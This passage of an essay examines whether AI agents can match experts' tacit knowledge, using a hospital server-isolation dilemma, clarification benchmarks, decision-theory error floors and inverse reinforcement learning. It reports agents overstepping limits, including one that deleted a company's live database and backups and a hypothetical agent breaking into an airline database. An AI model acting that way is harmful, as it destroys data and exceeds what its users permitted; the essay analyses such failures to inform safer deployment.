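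### Learning to talk like an expert

Collins spent decades talking with gravitational-wave physicists without doing their work, and according to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, he could eventually more or less pass as one of them. He calls this interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language gained by talking with its practitioners rather than by practising. He contrasts it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

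Collins and his colleague Robert Evans study interactional expertise with an imitation game based on Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who only pretends to. If judges cannot tell them apart, the pretender has interactional expertise. In the experiments that Cardiff University lists, colour-blind people, who had spent their lives hearing others talk about colour, passed as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, because they had spent little time with the few people who do. Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist.

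*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment in which blind people imitated sighted people better than sighted people imitated blind people. In the original game, the judges write their own questions, so a pretender may succeed because the questions were easy. Arsal and colleagues instead asked everyone to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, and showed the judges one answer at a time. They again found evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by being immersed in it.

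These results count against a simple version of the strong claim. If language carried none of a group's tacit knowledge, nobody could pass these tests through conversation. Collins still thinks the results fit his view of language models, because the pretenders who passed had lived among the people they imitated, while the models learned mainly from writing.

The tests also measure how people talk, so a colour-blind person can pass one without being able to tell a red wire from a green one. An agent might likewise discuss intrusions as fluently as the head of security and still isolate the wrong server, so a hospital that tested it only in conversation could badly overestimate its ability.

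### Getting the rule from the expert's decisions

An expert who can't state a rule can often say what she would do in a particular case. The reward models described earlier learn from such choices, but they store what they learn as numbers that people can't easily read. Other researchers have tried to turn experts' choices into written rules.

*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) uses structured questions to put an expert's judgment into words. Suppose three facts would favour waiting at 2 a.m.: the request is approved, the administrator has confirmed the migration, and the data is going to a known machine. Each fact can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. If the head of security would wait when only the administrator's confirmation is in place, she should also wait when either or both of the other facts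 are true as well. Her one answer therefore settles four of the eight combinations. With 20 such facts there are over a million combinations, so the method needs these shortcuts to be practical.

The head of security would get a written rule without having to formulate it herself. But somebody must first list the right facts, and each fact must always push her judgment in the same direction. An administrator's confirmation of a migration might usually reassure her, but make her more suspicious if it came within seconds at 2 a.m. The paper's cybersecurity example also takes its factors and logic from a US government standard, so it doesn't test whether the method can capture a security expert's unwritten judgment.

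In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a model infer the rule from what experts did. They used 700 online conversations between maths tutors and young pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Every mistake came with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read 320 of the conversations and wrote down the steps experts seemed to follow. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used a three-step guide that other researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

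GPT-4o then used each guide to respond to mistakes in 122 conversations it had not seen. It also graded the answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. On average across the three grades, answers written with the guide from the experts' behaviour scored 0.25 points higher than those written with the guide from the interviews, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

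In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring read one of the guides, or none, and wrote their own replies. The table shows how much more useful and caring the experts' replies still were.

| Guide the novices read | Experts' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
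| Written by the model from the conversations | −0.09 |

The novices who read the guide based on the conversations scored about as well as the experts. This is evidence that experts' decisions can contain useful guidance that interviews miss.

The paper's title overstates these results. The guide from the conversations was better than the interview guide mainly at producing caring replies, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. Its instructions include well-known teaching advice, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement. When Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall, although they were less useful. But in a repeat with 420 conversations, the guide from the conversations scored significantly higher overall than the tips.

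Cho and colleagues repeated the work with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote better guides than the one from the interviews. But the guides they wrote from the conversations were not significantly better than those they wrote without seeing any conversations. These models may already have known most of what the conversations could teach them. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and much weaker model, could not write a guide that improved its replies. The stronger models' better results support the capability view, but it is unclear how much those models learned from the experts.

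The grades may also miss what the experts know. Eight people with tutoring experience graded a sample of the replies, and their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). A blunt reply would score low on caring even if an expert teacher had a good reason for it. The experiment shows that a model can produce replies that score well on three stated criteria, which is easier than recovering an expert's own ranking. Tutoring examples are also fairly complete, because the conversation contains most of what the tutor saw, whereas a record that a security analyst isolated a server may leave out the phone call that convinced her to do it.

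### When the expert may lack the skill too

Difficulty explaining a decision is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because people also struggle to explain guesses. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and clear, prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

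In one example, nurses could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues the nurses were relying on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had developed real skill because sick infants show regular signs and the nurses soon learned whether they had been right.

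Kahneman and Klein also describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. His predictions kept coming true, which strengthened his mistaken belief that he could spot the disease early.

Chick sexers meet both conditions. The anatomy of chicks stays the same, and experts checked trainees' work. Professionals settled disagreements by cutting the chick open on the spot. According to Biederman and Shiffrar, one hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each chick they identified correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake.

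Security analysts often work without such feedback, even when they act on an alert. If an analyst isolates a server and the copying stops, she may think she has stopped a theft even if the copying was part of a migration. Attackers also change their methods to avoid detection, so a cue that worked last year may mislead her now. She may still be good at parts of the job. For example, she can open a suspicious attachment on a test machine and see what it does, and after a few thousand of these her first impressions may be very reliable. But she may have seen only two or three real thefts by someone with a valid password, which is too few to learn how they differ from migrations.

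The head of security's years of experience may have given her confidence but not much skill at making that decision. Her tacit knowledge would then be a smaller obstacle to AI than the structural view suggests, because a model would have less of it to miss. But the capability view would also be weaker, because an agent trained on her preferences would learn her habits, including the bad ones. To do better than her, the agent would need cases in which someone had established what really happened. Kahneman and Klein accept that simple statistical formulas often beat experts where cues are weak, because formulas apply the cues consistently. An agent might have the same advantage over her, but only if the evidence contains a cue that distinguishes thefts from migrations.

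## What instructions and records leave out

Much of what an agent needs for a good decision is easy to put into words but may still not reach the agent. An order may have two meanings, someone may know the deciding fact but not have recorded it where the agent can read it, or the hospital may never have decided what it wants. A better model helps a great deal with ambiguous orders, less with missing facts, and very little with choices nobody has made.

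### Orders with more than one meaning

In the paper for the Australian Army, Freestone argues that the problem lies more in natural language, which will not improve, than in the models, which will. He treats all communication as an attempt to control another's actions without force, and compares languages by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much context the receiver has to supply.

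Natural language can express very complex commands, but it evolved among people who both cooperated and competed, so people use it to deceive as well as inform. It also leaves a lot to context. "She didn't like those and we all know why" means little to anyone who missed the start of the conversation. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs. Military language falls in between. Armies use standard formats for orders and make soldiers repeat messages back, but a commander still doesn't need to say that he wants to avoid casualties.

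Freestone cites the attempts since the 1960s to program computers in plain English as evidence that the gap is hard to close. They failed mainly because plain English is ambiguous and depends on context. He recommends that the army keep language models and agents to low-stakes work such as summarising, translating and searching databases. He says agents should not issue orders or make decisions in open-ended situations, and a person should approve any output that leads to action outside the system. He also wants agents to give a "back brief", in which they restate an instruction in their own words before carrying it out.

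Natural language is ambiguous, as Freestone says, but a receiver who has the context can often work out what the speaker meant, and models now do this with much everyday language. One of his examples comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. When people are told that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks, they infer that Ralph shares Africa with other elephants but has his own tusks. Current language models can infer this without the explicit explanation that traditional programs needed.

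Models can also fill some gaps in instructions for real work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had succeeded every time with full instructions. Given three tries at each task, it still succeeded on 60.5% of those missing one detail, without asking anyone. Half the tasks in the set were included because agents had consistently failed them without the missing details, so its success rate would probably be higher for ordinary omissions.

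Freestone accepts that training on military doctrine would help a model interpret orders, and that a model that kept learning from its users would misunderstand them less. This weakens his case against the language itself, because developers can supply at least some of the missing context. He also argues that people are reliable partly because they feel guilt and others can punish them, whereas nobody can court-martial an agent. That would be a reason for caution even if every order were perfectly clear.

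An unambiguous command language would not solve the hospital's problem either. "Isolate server 14" has only one meaning, but at 2 a.m. the agent would still not know whether to isolate the server.

#### The Genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan agree that requests always leave something out. They point out that people usually cope, because a reasonable person guesses correctly from context or knows when to ask. A friend who goes to get you coffee won't come back with a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger. AI agents sometimes neither guess correctly nor ask, and Schneier and Raghavan propose to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. They call this measure the Genie coefficient, after the Gini coefficient of inequality and the genies that grant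 wishes too literally.

They distinguish two kinds of failure. In a Dionysus failure, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, the agent follows the wording of a request but does something the user never wanted, such as changing the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. In a golem failure, the agent does what the user wanted but causes damage along the way, such as breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. A hospital agent told to stop large transfers at night would commit a Dionysus failure if it blocked the nightly backup, and a golem failure if it stopped a real theft by disconnecting every ward.

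Schneier and Raghavan would test agents in copies of real systems that contain tempting shortcuts, and would weight each failure by the harm it could cause. They would also vary the harness, the software that controls a model's tools and freedom to act. They would score usefulness too, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions.

This proposal has no results yet. Agents' scores improving with each generation of models would support the capability view on ambiguous orders. But human judges would have to decide how a reasonable person would have understood each request, which only works if reasonable people agree. The hospital's heads of surgery and security, both reasonable people, disagree about whether to isolate the server.

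### A fact that nobody wrote down

In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) separates flaws that are wrong in any program, such as memory errors, from flaws that depend on what the program is for. He expects AI to find and fix memory errors with little human help. His example of the second kind is a database of patient records. The rule is that only doctors with US citizenship may see the records, but the program also admits nurse practitioners with US citizenship. The program doesn't state the rule, so an AI that reads the code can see that nurse practitioners have access, but not whether that is a mistake.

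This differs from tacit knowledge because a compliance officer could state the rule in one sentence. A better model can look for it in more places, such as staff handbooks and old emails, and is more likely to notice that something needs explaining. But Saxe warns that the necessary context may not be in any document the agent can reach. He also notes that modern programs belong to larger systems run by several organisations, which don't share their code with one another. Similarly, the only record of the hospital's migration might be in a contractor's calendar. The agent could then estimate how likely a migration was, but it could not look up the answer.

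Sometimes an instruction leaves out a limit the user had in mind. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment. The user meant it to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

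Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property, but it does not supply missing facts. Saxe imagines a proof that a program can never read secrets or modify protected files as long as its input data is safe. The program downloads that data from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those sites, the data may no longer be safe. The proof would still be correct, but it would no longer guarantee that the program can't read secrets or modify protected files.

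The hospital could likewise prove that only people on an approved list can open patient records, and the proof would hold even if the list still included someone who left last year. Better AI makes proofs easier to produce and can point out doubtful assumptions. Someone still has to check whether the assumptions are true, which here means knowing who has left.

### A rule that nobody has decided

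Saxe adds that some bugs require "a human decision about what the rules should be". Suppose the hospital wrote its rule about doctors before it employed any nurse practitioners, and nobody has since considered whether the rule should cover them. The compliance officer then has no past decision to recall. A good model could set out the options, look up what other hospitals do, and predict which option management would choose, but if it acted on that prediction, it would be setting hospital policy.

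A human analyst working alone at 2 a.m., with no guidance on how much disruption the hospital will accept, also sets policy when she decides whether to isolate the server. A model might choose more wisely than she would. It might even predict the managers' answer very accurately, but only if they would agree with one another. Otherwise there is no definite answer to predict, however capable the model is.

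Two position papers from 2026 make a general argument of this kind about agent security. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) says that ambiguity is a problem that "even a theoretically perfect model cannot resolve without human input". In one example, a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, and "urgent" could mean that an email has a deadline within 24 hours or carries a particular label. In another, a developer asks an agent to look into a bug report that says to download and run a program from the internet. Running it may be the quickest way to reproduce the bug, but it could also let an attacker steal passwords. Whether to take that risk depends on the organisation's policy.

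The email example is weaker than the claim it illustrates. After a year, a human assistant usually knows what their employer considers urgent, and Xiang and colleagues themselves suggest that agents could learn preferences from earlier conversations. Even a perfect model would not know this on its first day. The claim is therefore true of a model with a given body of information, but the user may have supplied the missing information long before the request.

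In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue similarly that no model can create missing information. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that all relied on people for some security decisions. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let them write rules. None used the main automated alternative, in which an AI checks each action against what the user seems to want.

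Wang and colleagues see this as large-scale evidence that human participation is more reliable. They limit their claim to "current capabilities", and the evidence shows what companies trusted in April 2026, so we can infer little from it about what better models will need. The argument from missing information is stronger because it applies to any model, but it supports only the weak structural claim that somebody has to add information. Neither paper shows that a model couldn't use the information once it had it.

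### Whether agents notice and ask

If a person has the missing information, an agent can ask for it, but first it must notice that something is missing and realise that it can't find the answer itself.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in April with 300 database and programming tasks, deliberately leaving three to five gaps in each. For instance, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without saying how quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered questions about the gaps. The table shows the results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

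| Model | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

The four models did the work itself almost equally well but differed widely in how well they asked for missing information. They did worse on the programming tasks, where none solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. An agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task, so even a model that noticed most of the gaps usually failed.

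Newer models seem to be much better at this. Trinh and colleagues gave each model a score that combines the share of gaps it asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant. The highest score in their April paper was 57.5 out of 100. A later leaderboard from Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, lists Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The leaderboard scores may be calculated differently, but both are higher than any combined score in the April paper and any success rate it reports for models that could ask questions.

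Developers can also train models to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions, and it got better at both asking and solving tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, the agent correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. This is good evidence for the capability view, since it shows that models are learning to notice gaps.

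#### Gaps that are harder to notice

A vague word, as in "quick pit stops", can prompt a question, but an instruction that leaves out a restriction, such as a file the agent must not open, looks complete. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared the effects of leaving out different information in 20,160 runs across 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses. Without the goal in their instructions, agents finished only 13.8% of runs, against 77.0% with full instructions. Without the restrictions, they finished 77.5% of runs but obeyed the missing restrictions in only 4.7%, and no run did both.

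Huang and colleagues estimated how many more runs would have succeeded if every agent that asked a question had then performed as well as it did with full instructions. The share of successful runs would have risen by 24.1 percentage points when the instructions left out the goal, but by only 3.2 points when they left out the restrictions.

The 4.7% result is a warning against relying on agents to ask, though it doesn't measure how often they break unwritten rules in practice. Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools that broke the restrictions, and a new employee might have used some of them too. A hospital's unwritten rules are mostly restrictions, such as never disconnecting the pharmacy system during a shift change. An agent that doesn't know of such a rule can do its job without finding a gap in its instructions that would prompt it to ask.

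The amount of damage an action could do also had little effect on whether agents went ahead. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness on 2,208 versions of routine software-management instructions, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Some versions left unclear which object the user meant, and some placed the same action on a shared or live system where a mistake could spread and could not be undone. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it was not. They asked more often when the target was unclear, but many still guessed. When the target was clearly named, 67.9% of their actions were correct and within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions.

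These were mostly small models, and stronger ones may be more careful. The harness also made a difference. The same OpenAI model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in another. A hospital could therefore get an agent to ask for clarification more often by changing its harness, without waiting for a better model.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve an agent's work. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rephrased 74 web tasks in their own words. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 69% of the requirements on average with the original instructions and 44% with the rephrased ones. Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked were about something the user had left out. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting,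 its score on the rephrased tasks fell from 43.4% to 42.1%.

In 59.9% of the cases where rephrasing lowered the score in those tasks, the agent had tried to do what the user said and got some of it wrong. In just 17.1%, it lost points solely because of things the user had never mentioned, so missing information was not the main problem. Better models could avoid many of the other errors without asking anyone for more information.

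### What asking cannot do

Missing information helps agents less the later they receive it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) hid information from agents and supplied it at different points in the work. In one set of tasks, agents succeeded 40% of the time when they never learned the missing goal and 80% when they had it from the start. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised success to 78%, but supplying it 30% of the way through raised success to only 50%, and supplying it after the 70% point didn't help. Details about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway through.

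On their own, agents asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and both asked about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the hospital, the copying would also continue while the agent waited for an answer.

Pu and colleagues note that questions also interrupt people, delay the work, and make users trust the agent less if they come too often. People who have to approve too many requests may also stop reading them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that extra questions can bring in irrelevant or unusable information, which offsets what the agent learns from them.

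In HiL-Bench and LHAW, the simulated person always has the answer, but in real work the night engineer may never have heard of the migration, and the administrator may be asleep. If a thief controls the administrator's account, a message to that account will reach the thief, who will confirm that everything is fine. The agent needs to know whom to ask and which channel to use, as well as when to ask.

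If the hospital hasn't decided how much disruption it will accept, an agent that phones the duty manager to ask will probably get one tired person's answer, and a different manager might say the opposite the next night. Xiang and colleagues suggest that agents ask such questions when they start work, as a new assistant would in the first weeks of a job. The hospital could decide during the day, with the heads of surgery and security present, how long the wards can do without patient records and who may authorise a shutdown. It could also require contractors to enter every migration in a calendar that the agent can read. If a contractor forgets, the agent will still have to find out that night whether the copying is a migration.

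## How much error remains with a perfect model

Even a perfect model will sometimes choose wrongly if nothing the agent can read explains the copying. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate how much harm would remain and how much of it an extra fact would prevent.

### The error floor

The calculation uses a loss, a number for how bad each result would be. Suppose that 30% of events like the one at 2 a.m. are attacks, and that the loss is 40 for isolating the server during a legitimate job, 100 for ignoring an attack, and 0 for a correct choice. The unit doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both mistakes.

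An agent with no further evidence loses 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average if it always isolates the server, and 0.3 × 100 = 30 if it always waits. The best it can do is isolate, so its error floor is 28. In general, the floor is

F(X) = E[ min_a E[ L(a, S) | X ] ].

Here S is the true situation (attack or legitimate job), X is the available evidence, a is an action, and L(a, S) is the loss from taking that action in that situation. E is an average. The inner average is the expected loss from an action, given the right conclusions from the evidence. The "min" is the lowest of these expected losses across the possible actions, and the outer average is taken over all the evidence that might turn up.

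If every mistake counts as 1, the floor is the lowest possible error rate, known as the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) defines it as "the minimal inevitable error of any classifier". With no evidence, the hospital's lowest error rate is 30%, which an agent achieves by always waiting. Always isolating is wrong 70% of the time but does slightly less harm, so accuracy alone is a poor guide here, as it was with Epp's false alarms.

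The best action also depends on the loss assigned to each mistake. If the head of surgery sets the loss from a needless isolation at 60, isolating loses 42 on average and the agent should wait. The floor can't be calculated until someone has chosen these numbers, so it measures the harm from missing facts but not the harm from decisions the hospital has never made.

### Ability and information in the hospital

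In practice, the agent has records to read. Suppose that in half the cases, a good enough reader can tell from the records whether the case is an attack, perhaps because an old email mentions the migration. In the other half, the records fit both explanations equally well, and 30% of those cases are attacks too.

A weak reader that notices nothing useful loses 28 per case. A perfect reader loses nothing in the settled half of cases and 28 per case in the rest, for an average of 14. Better models can therefore halve the loss but can't reduce it further. The perfect reader isolates the server in every unsettled case, and the job is legitimate in 70% of them, so it isolates the server needlessly in 35% of all cases.

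The best human analyst would also lose 14 per case if she had only these records. If she does better, she has other information, such as what a colleague told her about the migration.

The value of a new piece of information Z is the amount by which it lowers the floor:

V(Z) = F(X) − F(X, Z),

where F(X, Z) is the floor for someone who has both the old evidence and the new. It is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore a useless fact. The information is worth getting if its value is greater than its cost.

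Suppose the agent can ask about the copying and get a truthful answer, but asking adds a loss of 5. In an unsettled case, the answer lowers the expected loss from 28 to 0, before counting the loss from asking, so asking is well worth it. The perfect reader needs to ask only in the unsettled half of cases, which adds an average of 2.5 per case. The weak reader can't tell which cases are settled, so it has to ask every time, which adds 5 per case.

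| | Loss without asking | Loss with a truthful answer available |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reader | 28 | 5 |
| Perfect reader | 14 | 2.5 |

A perfect reader avoids the loss that comes from misreading the evidence, but not the loss that comes from lacking it. More information removes the loss from missing evidence and also some of the loss from misreading, because an answer by telephone helps even a reader who missed the email. In this example, a weak reader with a telephone does better than a perfect reader without one.

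That result depends on the question adding little loss and on the answer being available and true. If the administrator picks up only 60% of the time and a failed call also adds a loss of 5, the perfect reader loses 8.1 per case instead of 2.5. If a thief could intercept the question and send the same reassuring reply as the real administrator, the reply would have no value, because the chance of an attack would still be 30% after the agent read it.

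#### When a fact is worth knowing

A fact has value only if it could change the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of a sweet manufacturer planning a recipe with out-of-date prices. Using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the planner loses nothing by not asking. The true price of maltose does change the recipe and is therefore worth knowing. (Tang and colleagues measure value by the worst case rather than the average, but the principle is the same.)

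The value of a missing fact also depends on what information the agent already has. In one of their transport tasks, telling the planner about a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself, but it mattered once the planner had the other missing facts. The address of the machine receiving the hospital's data may be useless until the agent also has the address the contractor uses.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method for language models. Before each question, the model estimates how much the answer would improve its decision and asks only if the improvement is worth the interruption. Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, which ignores how much is at stake. Across four kinds of task, the new method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the model has to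 estimate the probabilities itself, so if those estimates are poor, it will also misjudge which questions are worth asking.

More data of the same kind can't always resolve an uncertainty that a direct answer would. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example equivalent to two coins. One lies under a cup, and all the training data come from flipping the other. After a million flips, the chance that the hidden coin shows heads is still 50%, while one look under the cup settles it. Ten years of network logs would be like those flips if they never recorded why anyone copied anything.

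Young also proves that some kinds of training can lead separately trained models to agree completely while the uncertainty stays the same. A hospital that isolated the server only when five agents all agreed might therefore think a case was clear when it wasn't.

### An opponent who imitates normal work

Security differs from most other uncertain work because the attacker can change the evidence. A thief who knows what migrations look like can copy the data at the usual hour and speed, with the usual tools. The records then fit both theft and migration more often, so even a perfect model makes more errors.

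Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of attacks and legitimate jobs still differ. An alarm that fires on certain patterns in those records will flag some share of the attacks and some share of the legitimate jobs. TV is the largest amount by which the first share can exceed the second, whichever patterns the alarm uses. It is 0 if attacks and legitimate jobs produce every pattern equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same pattern.

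If attacks and legitimate jobs are equally common, every detector's error rate is at least

(1 − TV) / 2.

Suppose the best possible alarm fires on 70% of attacks and 10% of legitimate jobs, so that the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6. It misses 30% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate jobs, for an average error rate of 20%. A lower average would require a difference of more than 0.6 between the two shares, which no model of any size can achieve using only those records.

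The hospital's odds aren't equal, but its unequal losses nearly offset them, since always isolating loses 28 and always waiting loses 30. Its floor lies between 28 × (1 − TV) and 30 × (1 − TV), so with a TV of 0.6 it would be between 11.2 and 12. If thieves used better AI to imitate migrations and TV fell to 0.3, the floor would rise to about 20. Better AI could therefore raise the floor as well as bring defenders closer to it.

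*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) gives a limit on detecting an attacker who spreads snooping over as many as 10,000 fake identities. Each identity makes only three ordinary-looking requests, and the defender sees only the requests and the responses. If the whole stream looks exactly like normal traffic, no detector can do better than random guessing.

They also tested detectors on seven attack patterns, only two of which had appeared in training. One statistical detector caught every attack that followed a familiar pattern but only 3% of the others. Those misses mostly reflect a weakness of that detector, not a limit on how low the error rate can go. With 10,000 identities, a method that adds up weak evidence over time caught 60 of 70 attacks, including at least 40 of the 50 with unfamiliar patterns. The first detector caught at most six of those 50. The traffic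 contained the evidence needed to catch most of these attacks, so a high error rate from one detector doesn't show that a better model would fail too.

Imitating normal work can also slow an attacker down. A thief who never copies more than an administrator needs on a normal day may take months to steal the whole database. But an administrator may legitimately copy everything at once during a migration, so a thief who imitates a migration loses little time.

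#### Traps and extra sensors

According to Tavakkoli and colleagues, a defender can exploit an already visible difference, add context such as stronger authorisation, disclose less, or accept some leakage. Disclosing less reduces the harm from a mistake. If no account could copy more than a fifth of the records and the loss fell in proportion, the loss from ignoring an attack would be 20 instead of 100. The average loss from always waiting would then be 6, less than a perfect reader's in the original example, though the hospital would have to arrange special permission for real migrations.

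An extra sensor can raise TV but can't lower it, because a detector can ignore the new reading. If a log of who is in the building raised TV from 0.6 to 0.8, the lowest possible error rate with equal odds would fall from 20% to 10%. For this reason, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that "irreducible" uncertainty is not absolute. Two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate completely with a second.

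The improvement is an average, so a new measurement can still make a particular case less clear. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a sale that looks almost impossible from the first few features. Learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse may move the predicted chance closer to even. The hospital's agent might likewise be sure that a small nightly transfer is routine until a new sensor shows that the receiving machine is only a day old.

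Traps such as Epp's planted passwords also raise TV, because attackers use them and honest people don't. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) designed a trap with a mathematical guarantee. A system stores k possible passwords for each user, and a separate server records which one is real. Someone who steals and cracks the password file sees all k but can't tell them apart. If k is 20, an intruder who tries to log in with one of them has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm. Real users would rarely type a decoy by accident, so TV for these logins is about 0.95 or higher, and the lowest possible error rate with equal odds is 2.5% or less.

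The guarantee holds only if the decoys look as plausible as the real password and the intruder hasn't also broken into the separate server. It doesn't cover a thief who tricked the administrator into revealing his password, as the hospital's thief may have done, because that thief never sees the decoys. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results from trials of such traps by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but also a warning that they could create a false sense of security. A trap that hasn't been triggered is reassuring only if a thief would probably have triggered it.

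### Working out goals from behaviour

These calculations assume the agent knows the losses. If the hospital has never written them down, the agent could try to infer them from what the head of security does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. They usually describe goals with a reward function, which scores how good each result is.

Suppose she isolates a server when she thinks the chance of an attack is 30%. If she is minimising her expected loss, an ignored attack must be more than 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad for her as a needless isolation. It could be 2.5 times as bad, as in the example, or 25 times. If she also waits at 25%, the ratio must be below 3. More cases would narrow the range further. No number of cases would show whether her losses are 40 and 100 or 80 and 200, but the agent doesn't need their absolute sizes because both pairs lead to the same decisions.

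Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are compatible with an expert's behaviour. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, known probabilities of moving from one to another, and an expert who always acts optimally. If she always takes action 1, a reward function R fits her behaviour exactly when, for every other action a,

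(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, R lists the reward in each situation. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between situations after each action. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R is the total reward she can expect from each situation if she keeps acting as usual. The condition therefore means that taking a different action once would never increase the total she can expect.

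Many reward functions would make the expert's behaviour optimal. One of them gives zero for everything, which makes every choice equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the expert's behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the expert's behaviour doesn't show that it picks the right function.

Experts who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their reward function, but some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that their behaviour fixes the function only "up to a state-dependent potential". Adding such a potential is like paying someone a bonus for entering a room and taking it back when they leave. It changes the reward for individual steps but gives them no reason to behave differently. Researchers remove the ambiguity by adding assumptions, called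 normalisations.

#### When the expert may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the expert acts well. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given.

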